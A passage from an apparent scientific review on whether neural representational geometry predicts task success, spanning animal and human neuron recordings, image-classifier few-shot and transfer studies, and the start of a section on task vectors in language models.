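The closest parallel comes from *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, in which mice had to combine a sample cue with a later test cue to decide which way to turn. The rewarded direction followed an XOR rule, a nonlinear combination of the cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, information about that direction was 86% lower per cell on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex. The mice took about as long on both kinds of trial, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention. However, on correct trials the mouse turns in the rewarded direction, so some of the information about that direction may concern the planned movement.

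By contrast, Han and Helmchen (2025), in *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning*, found that dimensionality hardly changed when expert mice made mistakes. They trained 15 mice to lick one of two ports after a tone and a matching sandpaper texture, and imaged neurons in the touch area of the cortex and in two parietal areas. When the mice made mistakes, activity carried less information about the task. In the touch area and one of the parietal areas, the directions that encoded the task lined up less well with the directions of activity that groups of neurons shared.

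This only partly challenges Rigotti and colleagues, because the two teams measured different quantities. Han and Helmchen measured the share of principal components needed to explain 70% of the variance across trials, a form of pooled dimension. Each tone also came with a fixed texture, so there were only two stimulus conditions. Their average responses could differ along only one direction, so between-condition dimensionality could hardly fall.

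Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that many apparent conflicts arise in this way. For example, the activity of a rat's grid cells, which track its position, lies on a doughnut-shaped surface. The surface is two-dimensional, but the activity spans about six dimensions of the space in which researchers record it. Both numbers are correct, and Perich warns against treating either kind of dimensionality as a complete measure of what a brain area computes.

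Some memory errors do involve losing the remembered content. *Short-term memory errors are strongly associated with a drift in neural activity* examined neurons in the posterior parietal cortex that preferred one direction over another. The neurons with the strongest preferences on correct trials typically lost nearly all of it on error trials, and many neurons switched to the opposite direction. A decoder for the remembered direction might detect such errors, but a decoder for the remembered objects would have missed the errors that Rigotti and colleagues studied.

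### Learning can raise or lower dimensionality

If high dimensionality helped performance in general, it should rise as animals learn. Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020) found such a rise in *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys chose between two new pictures in each block of 80 trials. In "What" blocks, one picture brought a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, wherever they appeared. In "Where" blocks, the same odds applied to the left and right sides. No cue indicated which kind of block it was, so the monkeys had to infer the rule from their rewards. This is much closer to inferring a task than the memory experiment was.

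The researchers recorded 585 to 1,026 neurons at once. For each block, they subtracted the average activity for one choice from the average for the other, then counted the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance in these differences across a session. The count was 20 for the What blocks and 14 for the Where blocks. Each new pair of pictures produced activity in partly new directions, while the left and right sides recurred in every block and produced much of the same activity each time. The new directions reflected learning as well as appearance, because activity did not distinguish the two pictures when the monkeys first chose them.

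Most of the gap between 20 and 14 came from the first principal component, and without it the two kinds of block did not differ significantly. The expansion also built up over a whole session, whereas Rigotti and colleagues measured combinations within a single trial. Bartolo and colleagues say that research on mixed selectivity addresses a different question. They did not test whether dimensionality was lower when a monkey misjudged the rule.

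Their simultaneous recordings did let them follow single trials. Partway through each block, the better and worse options swapped without warning. For the first few trials after the swap, activity still resembled the earlier pattern, which suggests that the monkeys had not yet worked out the change. This evidence comes from where each trial's activity lay relative to the patterns before and after the swap, which dimensionality does not measure.

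*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* found a reduction in dimensionality. Two monkeys learned an XOR rule from scratch, in which a colour followed by a shape led to a reward only in certain pairings, such as blue with a square or green with a diamond. In the first experiment, the researchers recorded 376 neurons, starting with the monkeys' first session. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point, so the researchers tracked learning by how often the monkeys looked away early when no reward was coming. This behaviour became more selective over the sessions.

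Early in learning, a decoder could read the colour, the shape and their XOR combination. By the last stage, it read colour, shape and the shape's width less accurately, although width never affected the reward. Its accuracy for XOR had not changed significantly. Average accuracy over all 35 balanced splits fell, and the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 47% to 58%. The researchers found a similar shift when they reanalysed recordings from four other monkeys, made before and after the monkeys learned to judge whether two shapes matched.

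The paper suggests that training history may explain why its findings conflict with those of Rigotti and colleagues. Many laboratories teach a complex task in parts or alternate between tasks in blocks, so information that is irrelevant now may soon matter again. These monkeys trained on one complete task from the first day, and the width of the shape was always irrelevant.

The tasks' requirements may matter just as much. The XOR value is enough to predict the reward, so the brain's representations of colour and shape can weaken without making that prediction worse. In recall blocks, each of the 12 sequences requires a different response, so merging any two would cause mistakes. In both experiments the useful signal was a nonlinear combination, which survived as total dimensionality fell with XOR learning but weakened when the monkeys made memory errors. A monitor that treated low dimensionality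 as a sign of trouble would correctly flag the memory errors, but it would also flag monkeys that had mastered the XOR rule.

A measure tied to what the animal needs to read out may predict performance better. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* followed rats over eight sessions in a W-shaped maze and measured the error in reading out their position and velocity linearly from prefrontal activity. This error fell with learning and accounted for about half the variation in performance between sessions (R² = 0.51). The result for hippocampal activity was similar (R² = 0.48). However, performance and readout both improved over time, so a shared trend could account for much of the correlation.

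High dimensionality also occurs outside the prefrontal cortex. Posani, Wang and colleagues, in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. Outside the primary sensory areas, most neurons responded to mixtures of variables, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. Because mixing is so common, finding it in a brain area is weak evidence that the animal will get the next trial right.

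## Patients: the geometry of a hidden rule, discovered or told

Rigotti's monkeys already knew which task they were doing when they made memory errors. Studying how a subject infers the task requires an experiment in which the rule changes without warning. Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys on such an experiment. The correct response to each picture depended on a hidden context, which the monkeys had to work out from their rewards. Before the picture appeared, the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and two frontal areas represented the context in an abstract form. The geometry also changed with the monkeys' performance. But both animals had practised extensively before the recordings began, so the experiment could not show how this geometry arises.

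Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, gave a similar task to 17 epilepsy patients who had never seen it. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to locate the source of their seizures, and fine wires at the electrode tips recorded single neurons. The figures for this experiment come from the version of the study in Courellis's 2025 thesis and may differ slightly from the journal's.

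### A rule that reverses every answer

In each session, a patient saw four pictures, one at a time, and pressed a left or right button for each. A correct response earned 25 or 5 cents. There were two contexts with different correct responses, for example:

| Picture | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Left, 25¢ | Right, 25¢ |
| Fruit | Left, 5¢ | Right, 5¢ |
| Macaque | Right, 25¢ | Left, 5¢ |
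| Car | Right, 5¢ | Left, 25¢ |

Every response reversed between the contexts, but only half of the rewards changed. The context switched every 15 to 32 trials, and nothing on the screen marked the switch.

A patient who has learned the old responses will get the first trial after a switch wrong. Suppose the patient sees the person, presses left as before and learns that this is now incorrect. The car comes next. A patient who had learned four separate responses would press right, because that was correct the last time the car appeared, and would be wrong again. A patient who had inferred that all the responses reverse together would correctly press left, despite not having seen the car since the switch. The researchers therefore measured inference by accuracy on the first picture after the initial error that the patient had not yet seen since the switch.

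In the two-stage account, the contexts are the candidate tasks, and a trial with feedback works like a demonstration. The feedback was always accurate, so one error was enough to rule out the old context. Once patients had learned both sets of responses, they only had to recognise which task applied, so the experiment resembles task recognition more than task learning.

The patients completed 42 sessions, with new pictures each time. The researchers excluded six sessions in which patients performed at chance even on ordinary trials. In 22 of the remaining 36, accuracy on the first inference trial was significantly above chance. In the other 14 it was not, but patients still responded accurately by the end of each block. The researchers also gave the task to 49 people online, and about a quarter of them updated their responses slowly after a switch, so failure to infer is not limited to people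 with epilepsy.

### The hippocampus with and without inference

The researchers recorded 2,694 neurons across the 36 sessions, including 494 in the hippocampus. They counted each neuron's spikes for one second, starting 0.2 seconds after the picture appeared. Four pictures in two contexts gave eight conditions, and therefore 35 balanced splits, as in Bernardi's experiment.

The p values below compare each result with chance, and a value under 0.05 counts as significant.

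| Hippocampal measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering dimensionality | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Decoding of context | At chance (p = 0.12) | Above chance (p < 0.001) |
| Cross-condition generalisation for context | At chance (p = 0.51) | Above chance (p = 0.02) |
| Parallelism score for context | At chance (p = 0.55) | Above chance (p < 0.001) |

In sessions with inference, a second variable, which pair of pictures shared a response, also became abstract. In the example above, person and fruit always share a response, as do macaque and car. The hardest of the 35 splits, a three-way version of XOR, also became readable. The hippocampus therefore gained abstract variables and separability at the same time, a combination also found in the bent square.

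The increase in shattering dimensionality is small on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The test behind it (p = 0.003) compared the 35 splits, which all use the same neurons and eight conditions, so it gives little idea of how much the result would vary between patients. Patients in the inference sessions might also have been better at the task, so the researchers matched ten sessions of each kind for accuracy on ordinary trials (92.8% and 94.7%). Shattering dimensionality was then 0.57 without inference and 0.58 with it, which is not a significant difference. The matched sessions had fewer neurons, which makes differences harder to detect, but context was still decodable and abstract only in the sessions with inference. The evidence is therefore stronger for a link between context and inference than for one between overall separability and inference.

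In sessions without inference, a decoder could still distinguish the two contexts for individual pictures. Its average accuracy was 0.63, not significantly different from the 0.67 in sessions with inference. But the direction of the context signal varied from picture to picture. In sessions with inference, the directions were more nearly parallel, and a decoder trained on one picture also worked on another.

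This fits the patients' behaviour. Separate context signals for each picture are enough to produce the right responses late in a block, after the patient has seen every picture again. A shared direction would in principle allow one error to update the responses to all four pictures. The recordings show the shared direction but do not show that the brain uses it this way.

Context also affected the firing of single neurons more consistently across pictures. The researchers scored each neuron from 0 to 4. A neuron scored 4 if a change of context shifted its firing in the same direction for all four pictures, and 0 if the change raised its firing for two pictures and lowered it for the other two. The average score was 1.8 without inference and 2.9 with it. The representation of context remained abstract after the researchers removed about 40 neurons that individually responded to context, response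 or reward, so the result did not depend on a few specialised cells.

Average firing rates in the hippocampus were 60% lower in sessions with inference than in sessions without it. Excluding a few sessions with unusually high rates reduced this gap to 32%. Lower rates tend to bring the average patterns closer together, and the typical distance between the two sides of a split did fall, but the distance between the two contexts grew from 4.3 to 5.0 spikes per second. Randomly deleting spikes to match firing rates did not change the geometric results.

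Two control analyses make the contrast in the table less clear. When the researchers excluded either the sessions with high firing rates or the neurons from tissue where seizures began, the parallelism score for context was above chance even in sessions without inference. With those neurons excluded, decoding and generalisation for context stayed at chance. Patients who failed to infer may therefore have had a weak shared direction that a decoder could not reliably use on single trials.

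### Other brain areas

The ventral temporal cortex, which processes what objects look like, responded strongly to the pictures, and 73% of its neurons distinguished between them. A decoder for the pictures worked across contexts whether or not the patient made inferences, but the area never represented context abstractly. Its shattering dimensionality still rose from 0.66 to 0.70 in sessions with inference (p = 0.006), so overall separability can rise in an area that does not represent the hidden rule abstractly.

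Other areas changed in narrower ways. In sessions with inference, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex distinguished the pairs of pictures that shared a response, and the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps select actions, distinguished left from right responses. The amygdala distinguished the pairs in both kinds of session. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in monitoring performance, weakly represented context in an abstract form before the picture appeared, but a decoder could not read context there afterwards.

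In Bernardi's monkeys, by contrast, context was readable in all three recorded areas after the picture appeared. Courellis and colleagues suggest that context may first appear in the hippocampus and spread to the cortex with long practice. Testing this would require recording from the same subjects over much longer training. During the picture, the monkeys' hippocampus represented the choice in an abstract form, while the patients' represented the pairs of pictures. By construction, a decoder that generalises well for one of these variables must score below chance on the other. The monkeys saw abstract patterns and the patients saw recognisable objects, which may explain part of the difference between the species.

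### Before a wrong answer

In the sessions with inference, the researchers compared correct trials with errors, leaving out the first trial after each switch because its error was unavoidable. Shattering dimensionality in the hippocampus was 0.59 on correct trials and 0.54 on errors. A decoder trained on correct trials could read the context on other correct trials but not on errors. It also read the pairs of pictures less accurately on errors.

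The patients still saw the pictures properly when they made errors. Decoders could identify the picture groupings from activity in the ventral temporal cortex on error trials, and shattering dimensionality there was almost the same for correct trials (0.67) and errors (0.66). However, another analysis that grouped the splits by difficulty did find a drop on error trials, both there and in the amygdala. Prefrontal activity on error trials in Rigotti's experiment showed a similar pattern, where the objects could still be decoded but information about their combination weakened.

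This comparison cannot serve as a forecast because measurement continued after patients responded, which they did after 1.08 seconds on average. About a quarter of the spikes came after the response, so some of the difference could be a reaction to having chosen the wrong button.

Recordings from the second before the picture appeared provide better evidence. In that second, context was decodable before correct responses (p = 0.012) but not before errors (p = 0.47), and its parallelism score was above chance only before correct responses. The patient did not yet know which picture was coming or which button it would require, so the context signal cannot have been preparation for a particular response. Shattering dimensionality, which measures separability in general rather than for one relevant variable such as context, did not differ significantly (0.52 before correct responses, 0.51 before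 errors).

This result is the closest the neuroscience comes to a forecast, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular patient's next response will be wrong. As in the monkey studies, the decoder used artificial trials, which here were assembled from different patients and sessions. Some neurons may have contributed as few as one error trial for each condition.

A simpler baseline, the number of trials since the last context switch, might predict errors just as well. Errors are likely to be more common soon after a switch, when a patient may not have worked out the new context. The researchers balanced correct and error trials by condition, but they do not report matching them by position in the block. The result also weakened when they excluded neurons with strong responses to single variables. Context was then no longer significantly decodable before correct responses (p = 0.12),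 though decoding was still better than before errors.

Chance-level decoding also leaves the cause of the errors uncertain. If patients had held the wrong context in mind before every error, a decoder trained on correct trials should have predicted the wrong context and scored below 50%. An accuracy near 50% could mean that the hippocampus represented neither context, or that the pooled errors mixed wrong inferences with lapses of attention.

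It is also unclear whether the geometry causes successful inference. The nearest causal evidence comes from *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* (Barron, Reeve and colleagues, 2020). Mice learned that a sound came before a visual cue, and later that the visual cue came before a drop of sugar water. When they then heard the sound alone, they spent more time near the dispenser than after a sound linked to plain water. They had never experienced the sound together with the sugar, so this preference required them to connect the two lessons.

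The preference disappeared when researchers used laser light to silence neurons in the hippocampus during the sound, but not when they silenced them during the visual cue, which the mice had experienced directly with the reward. The hippocampus therefore contributes to this kind of inference. The experiment doesn't show whether the geometry matters, because silencing removes activity regardless of its arrangement. To test that, researchers would need to misalign the context directions without reducing the information about context.

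### Telling patients how the responses change

After the first session, an experimenter, following a script, told every patient that some pictures share a correct response, that the responses usually change together, and that it would help to notice which pictures go together. The break between sessions lasted about four minutes on average. The second session used new pictures, so patients had to learn new responses.

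The explanation left patients to infer from feedback which context was in force at any moment. In the two-stage account, it changed the set of tasks a patient would consider but did not determine which one they chose. It made "all four responses have reversed" a more plausible reason for an error than "this one response has changed".

Twelve patients met the criteria for the comparison:

| Group | Patients | Inference before the explanation | Inference after it | Context in the hippocampus |
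|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered the rule | 3 | Yes | Yes | Parallel directions in both sessions |
| Began after the explanation | 5 | No | Yes | Decodable and abstract only in the second session |
| Never inferred | 4 | No | No | Not decodable in either session |

In the five patients who began to infer, the share of hippocampal neurons that responded to context rose from 8% (6 of 75) to 18% (17 of 93). It stayed at 6% in the four who never inferred. These four had heard the same explanation and responded accurately on ordinary trials, so neither instruction nor practice alone was enough to produce the geometry.

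The researchers conclude that discovering the rule and being told it can lead to similar geometry. With equal numbers of neurons from each group, the parallelism scores for context in the second session were similar and well above chance in both the patients who discovered the rule and those who began after the explanation. The other measures support this conclusion less. Among the three patients who discovered the rule, generalisation for context was not significantly above chance in either session, and decoding was significant only in the first. The researchers attribute this to the small number of patients and neurons. Similar parallelism scores also do not establish that the representations are the same, because two groups can have equally parallel context directions but differ in other parts of their geometry.

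The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. Every patient had both completed a practice session and heard the explanation, so some of the five might have found the rule without help. One analysis found that their context directions were already slightly more parallel than chance before the explanation (p = 0.023), which suggests that some had partly learned the rule. A group that practised without an explanation would help to separate the effects of practice and explanation.

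These five patients may have made some of their errors because they inferred the wrong context. For error trials in the second session, the thesis reports a p value of 0.99 for decoding context. On a one-sided test, that implies below-chance accuracy, which would happen if the hippocampus often represented the wrong context. Courellis does not discuss this possibility, and with so few patients the evidence is only suggestive.

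### Tasks stated in words

In the thesis's other experiments, Courellis told patients exactly which task to do. They had no hidden rule to infer, so any mistake had to come from misunderstanding, forgetting or incorrectly carrying out the instruction.

In the first of these, 13 patients alternated between judging whether a picture belonged to a category and judging whether they had seen it before. They read the instruction once and then completed 40 trials. In the two frontal areas, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, the representation of the current task stayed stable for many minutes. In the hippocampus it kept changing, so a decoder trained at one time did not transfer well to another. A decoder fitted early in a session could therefore fail later even if the patient still knew the task. In the hidden-context experiment, however, the hippocampal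 representation was stable.

#### The cost of switching

A version with more frequent switches tested what happens just after an instruction. In 56 sessions with 35 patients, the task changed every eight trials. Patients could study the instruction for as long as they wanted, but the first response after a switch was still about 40% slower than the average for the block. Accuracy did not drop significantly.

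Courellis measured frontal activity during the second before each picture appeared. A decoder trained on the fourth to eighth trials after a switch could identify the task on those trials but not on the first. A separate decoder trained on first trials worked on those but failed on later ones. The two decoders used orthogonal directions that relied on largely different neurons. With only the decoder trained on later trials, the task would have seemed absent from frontal activity immediately after the instruction.

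The more clearly this early activity encoded the task, the faster the patient's first response. Before the slowest responses, the decoder trained on later trials performed below chance in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which means the activity there resembled the previous task. While the picture was shown, shattering dimensionality and generalisation for context were also lower on the first trial than on later ones in this area, but not in the pre-supplementary motor area.

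This result shows that there was a problem and also identifies the particular wrong task that the activity pointed to. It relates the strength of the signal to a range of response times, whereas the hidden-context experiment only compared correct responses with errors. But the signal predicts slower responses rather than errors, since patients were just as accurate on the first trial. Courellis notes that the effect of practice, which can reduce the slowdown from switching tasks, still needs study.

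#### New combinations of instructions

The last experiment tested zero-shot performance, which means doing a new task from its instruction without worked examples. On each trial, patients saw two pictures and followed three rules. One rule specified a property, either being alive or being able to fly. Another was a logical rule about how the pictures had to satisfy it, such as both or neither having the property. The third determined whether to press the left or right button. For example, a patient might have to press the right button if both pictures showed something alive. Two properties, four logical rules and two button rules gave 16 tasks.

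Seven patients completed 15 sessions. They practised the first four tasks in a tutorial, but the other 12 were new combinations. Patients were no less accurate on their first attempt at these (92.6% of trials correct) than when the tasks were repeated (91.2%), but they were slower.

Using the activity of the 451 neurons from the frontal areas, a decoder identified which of the 16 instructed tasks was in force 15–21% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. While the second picture was on screen, the property and the logical rule were both represented abstractly, which could support new combinations. The button rule could not be decoded from these neurons.

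One patient did a shorter version in both English and Spanish. The geometry of the logical rules was similar in the two languages, although individual neurons seemed to change what they responded to. Surgeons had removed large parts of this patient's frontal lobes, so Courellis treats the finding with caution.

The geometry cannot yet explain why patients succeeded on new tasks. Each task appeared in four blocks, so most of the analysed trials came from repeats, and the abstract arrangement may have formed only with practice. Courellis makes this point and proposes analysing the first attempts separately. But accuracy was above 90%, so even then there would be few failures for the geometry to predict.

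## Image recognition: predicting how well new categories are learned

In the brain experiments, researchers sorted trials into successes and failures and looked for differences in geometry. Image classifiers allow a stronger test, because a researcher can read a network's whole internal state and try the network on thousands of categories it has never seen. Two groups have used geometry to predict how accurate a classifier will be on new categories.

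### Learning a concept from a few pictures

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, used ResNet50, a network that had learned 1,000 categories from the ImageNet picture collection. They tested whether a classifier could tell apart any two of 1,000 other categories, such as the coati and the numbat, after a few examples of each.

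Without changing the network, the researchers passed the example pictures through it, recorded the activity in the last hidden layer, and averaged that activity for each category to get the category's prototype. The classifier then assigned each new picture to the category with the nearer prototype, which is equivalent to drawing a linear boundary halfway between the two prototypes. It was right 98.6% of the time on average with five examples per category, and 92.0% with one. When the network had random weights, accuracy with five examples was only 56%.

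### The signal-to-noise formula

Sorscher and colleagues derived the error rate from the shapes of the two clouds. For new pictures of concept a, which the classifier might confuse with concept b, the error is H(SNR). H gives the share of a normal distribution that lies more than SNR standard deviations above the mean, so an SNR of 0 means 50% error, 1 means 16% and 2 means 2%. The main terms are

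SNR = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D·m) + V_b/m + V_a)

- m is the number of example pictures of each concept.
- R_a² and R_b² are the sizes of the clouds, each the average squared distance of a concept's pictures from their centre.
- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a².
- D is the participation ratio of cloud a.
- V_a and V_b are the overlaps. Each is S times the cloud's variance along the line joining the centres, again divided by R_a².

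Suppose the clouds are equally large, S is 0.4, D is 25, and 5% of each cloud's variance lies along the line between the centres. Each overlap is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. With five examples, the top of the formula gives 0.2 and the bottom √(0.008 + 0.004 + 0.02), or 0.179. The SNR is 1.12 and the error 13%. Changing one property at a time gives these error rates:

| Change | One example | Five examples | Very many examples |
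|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 24% | 13% | 8% |
| Double the dimension D | 21% | 12% | 8% |
| Double the signal S | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Halve the variance along the line | 21% | 8% | 2% |

A high dimension, D, helps only when examples are few. The classifier compares a new picture with prototypes built from the examples it was given. In a cloud with few dimensions, the distance from the new picture to those examples varies a lot from one draw of examples to the next. In a cloud with many dimensions, these chance differences tend to average out. Extra examples also average them out, so D drops out of the formula as the number of examples, m, grows.

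V_a always affects accuracy, because new pictures vary along the line between the centres however accurately the classifier estimates those centres. A support vector machine can tilt its boundary to avoid some of this variation, but on ResNet50's clouds it did about as well as averaging until there were more than about eight examples.

When the clouds differ in size, the classifier makes more errors on one category than on the other. If cloud b has half the variance of cloud a and the other starting values stay the same, one example of each gives 57% error on pictures of a and 1% on pictures of b. The single example of a probably lies far from a's centre, so other pictures of a may be closer to b's example. Sorscher and colleagues found similarly uneven errors in real pairs of categories. With one example each of two flowers, the classifier recognised prairie gentians 87% of the time and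 plumbagos 44%.

### How well the formula fits

Sorscher and colleagues measured the clouds for all 1,000 new categories and predicted the error for every pair. The predictions closely matched the classifier's actual errors. The researchers also applied the formula to recordings from macaques that had viewed 64 computer-generated objects. Classifiers built on 168 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, reached 84% accuracy with five examples. Those built on V4, an earlier stage, reached 69%. The formula again predicted which pairs would be hard to tell apart. The researchers did the averaging and classifying on a computer, and the monkeys did not learn the concepts, so the test concerns what a downstream neuron could learn from this activity.

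The formula is more useful for explaining accuracy than for predicting it. The researchers estimated its terms from 500 labelled pictures of each new category, and anyone with that many could measure the classifier's accuracy directly. The formula also gives only the average error for a pair of concepts, so it can't be used to predict which pictures the classifier will get wrong.

Similar accuracy can come from quite different geometry. The clouds had a dimension of about 35 in ResNet50 and about 12 in the macaques' inferotemporal cortex. In the networks, dimension rose sharply in the early layers and fell in the late ones, while in the monkeys it was lowest in V4 and then grew. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) used brain scans and found that differences in accuracy between areas of human visual cortex came from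 the distance between centres, while differences between most network layers came from dimension. Dimension alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, even when the full formula predicts it well.

Sorscher and colleagues also replaced the example pictures with words. They took word vectors, computed separately from how often English words occur together, and fitted a rotation, shift and scaling that mapped the vectors for the 1,000 familiar categories onto their picture clouds. They then used the mapped names of two new categories as prototypes. Accuracy was 93.4%, slightly better than with one picture of each category. The word prototypes lay further from the true centres, but pictures varied less along the line between them. Averaging two or more pictures of each category gave higher accuracy than using the names.

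### Forecasting from familiar classes

Chou and colleagues asked whether measurements of only the classes a network already knew could predict how well it would support new ones. Their approach required no labelled pictures of the new classes.

The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and aeroplanes. They tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds, giving up to 48 networks per architecture. Every network correctly classified more than 99% of the training pictures and 88–95% of the test pictures. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new linear readout on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appears in CIFAR-10. They wanted to predict the accuracy of this readout.

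They repeated the comparison in 16 settings, which covered nine architectures, two training algorithms and a second set of new classes from ImageNet. The conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlation between each measure and accuracy on the new classes:

| Measure on the familiar classes | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |
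| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Average distance between points in a class | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Spread within classes relative to spread between them | −0.50 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence | −0.79 | 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |

Test accuracy and confidence, the obvious baselines, correlated positively with transfer in some settings and negatively in others. Among the VGG19 networks trained with the standard algorithm, those with higher accuracy on the familiar classes tended to do worse on the new ones (correlation −0.96). Higher effective dimension and effective utility went with better transfer in every setting.

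When the new pictures showed the same ten classes with added noise, fog or pixelation, test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a reliable one. Networks with random weights also have very high-dimensional clouds but generalise badly, so a higher dimension suggests better generalisation only among networks that have learned the familiar classes about equally well.

### Choosing between published models

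Chou and colleagues had used the sweep to choose their measures, so they needed a separate test. They took 20 architectures from the public PyTorch library, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always scored higher on ImageNet. When one set had clearly higher effective dimension and utility on ImageNet pictures, they predicted it would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

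In one RegNet model, for example, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2. Accuracy at classifying car models fell from 54.0% to 40.5%.

The rule favoured the older weights for 14 architectures and the newer weights for one, and made no prediction for the other five. Chou and colleagues report that it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%. These comparisons cover only 14 architectures. The poster adds the fifteenth, on which the rule was right for five of nine datasets, lowering its overall accuracy to 72%.

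Choosing by ImageNet accuracy is an easy baseline to beat because it always favors the newer weights. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), without measuring any geometry. The rule departed from that policy only for WideResNet, where it chose the newer weights and was right on eight of nine datasets, so its entire advantage over the policy comes from that one architecture. The rule was also much less reliable for vision transformers (12 of 27 comparisons) than for the convolutional networks that made up the rest (80 of 99). The sweep is the stronger evidence because it compared many networks that differed only in their training settings.

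Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, predicted correctly 62–76% of the time on the same task, so effective dimension and utility are not uniquely useful predictors. The benefit also faded when the researchers retrained the whole network on the new dataset instead of only the readout. Both sets of weights then reached about the same performance.

### Why compression can help and hurt

Networks with lower effective dimension were worse at learning new classes, even though the capacity formula predicts higher capacity when effective dimension is low. These results are consistent because the formula applies to the classes the researcher measured, while transfer depends on classes not used in training.

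Suppose a network learns only to tell dogs from cats. Coat length doesn't help with this task, so training can flatten both clouds along the coat-length direction without reducing accuracy. The network then lacks the direction needed to separate long-haired dogs from short-haired ones later. Low utility is a sign that training has removed directions that new tasks might need.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports both effects in a single network. It compares two layers, one of which had compressed its classes much more tightly. The tighter layer made fewer errors on the familiar classes (13.6% against 16.4%) but far more on eight other datasets (84.4% against 57.4%), though it was better at detecting that a picture came from an unfamiliar dataset. The layers sit at different depths, so compression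 may not explain the whole gap.

Sorscher and colleagues also found that high dimension helps with new classes, but for a different reason. In their formula, higher dimension reduces the noise from having few examples, and they measured dimension on the new classes. Chou and colleagues measured it on the old classes and trained their readouts on a whole dataset, where this noise matters much less, so lost information is the likelier explanation for their result.

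The direction of the spread matters as well as the number of dimensions. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. They measured a class's variance along the line joining two class centres and divided it by the squared distance between the centres. If a classifier uses the exact centres, its error on that pair of classes is at most four times this ratio, whatever the shape of the distributions. During training, the ratio fell sharply even where the total variance within classes stayed large. The networks had reduced variation along the lines between class centres but kept it in other directions, where it might be useful for later tasks.

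In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) tested how the direction in which clouds stretch affects accuracy. They randomly rotated each class's cloud about its own centre in DINOv3, a large vision network. This preserved each cloud's size, shape and centre, but the clouds no longer stretched towards the centres of rival classes. Accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet classes rose from 85.5% to 100%. Size alone explained little, since accuracy ranged from 62% to almost 100% across 89 classes of nearly equal radius.

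### From new readouts to prompts

Some of this geometry also appears in language models. Avidan and colleagues grouped the hidden states of Qwen3-32B by the word that came next in a collection of simple stories. The clouds stretched towards related words; for example, the rivals of "cookie" included "food" and "delicious". As before, rotating the clouds removed every error. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory of Sorscher and colleagues to LLaMA-3-8B. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) comes closer to task inference. It uses the same theory to estimate how well vision networks generalise to relational rules they did not train on. Each rule has its own cloud, so the clouds resemble task clouds more than label manifolds.

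So we can reasonably expect a language model to confuse two labels more often when their clouds lie close together or stretch towards each other. But the formula can't give the model's error rate on a prompt, because a language model's output matrix stays fixed and may not use the direction that separates the labels. Sorscher and colleagues built a new boundary for every pair of concepts, and Chou and colleagues trained a new readout for every dataset.

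In the image experiments, the examples only set the position of the boundary, and the cloud of coatis stayed the same whether the classifier was given one coati or five. In a prompt, each added demonstration can also move the hidden state of the new input, so the signal, dimension and overlaps may all change with m, whereas the formula holds them constant. A language model also has to infer its task, which was fixed from the start for the classifier.

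Chou and colleagues' results concern differences between networks. They list the extension to language as an open challenge, and a similar measure might identify which of two language models will learn new tasks better from demonstrations. But a measure taken once on familiar tasks gives each model a single value, so the prediction for a model would be the same for every prompt.

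## Task decodability: separation between tasks and accuracy in language models

A language model has to infer its task from the prompt, so its hidden states should differ between prompts that demonstrate different tasks. In 2023 two research groups found that a single vector can hold much of the information about the task. Researchers later studied whether models succeed more often on tasks whose hidden states are easier to tell apart.

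### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, isolated the vector in four steps:

1. Give the model demonstrations of a task, followed by a dummy query such as "plum" and an arrow.
2. Copy the hidden state at the last arrow after a chosen layer. This is the task vector.
3. Give the model a real query and an arrow, with no demonstrations.
4. Overwrite the hidden state at that arrow, at the same layer, with the task vector, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

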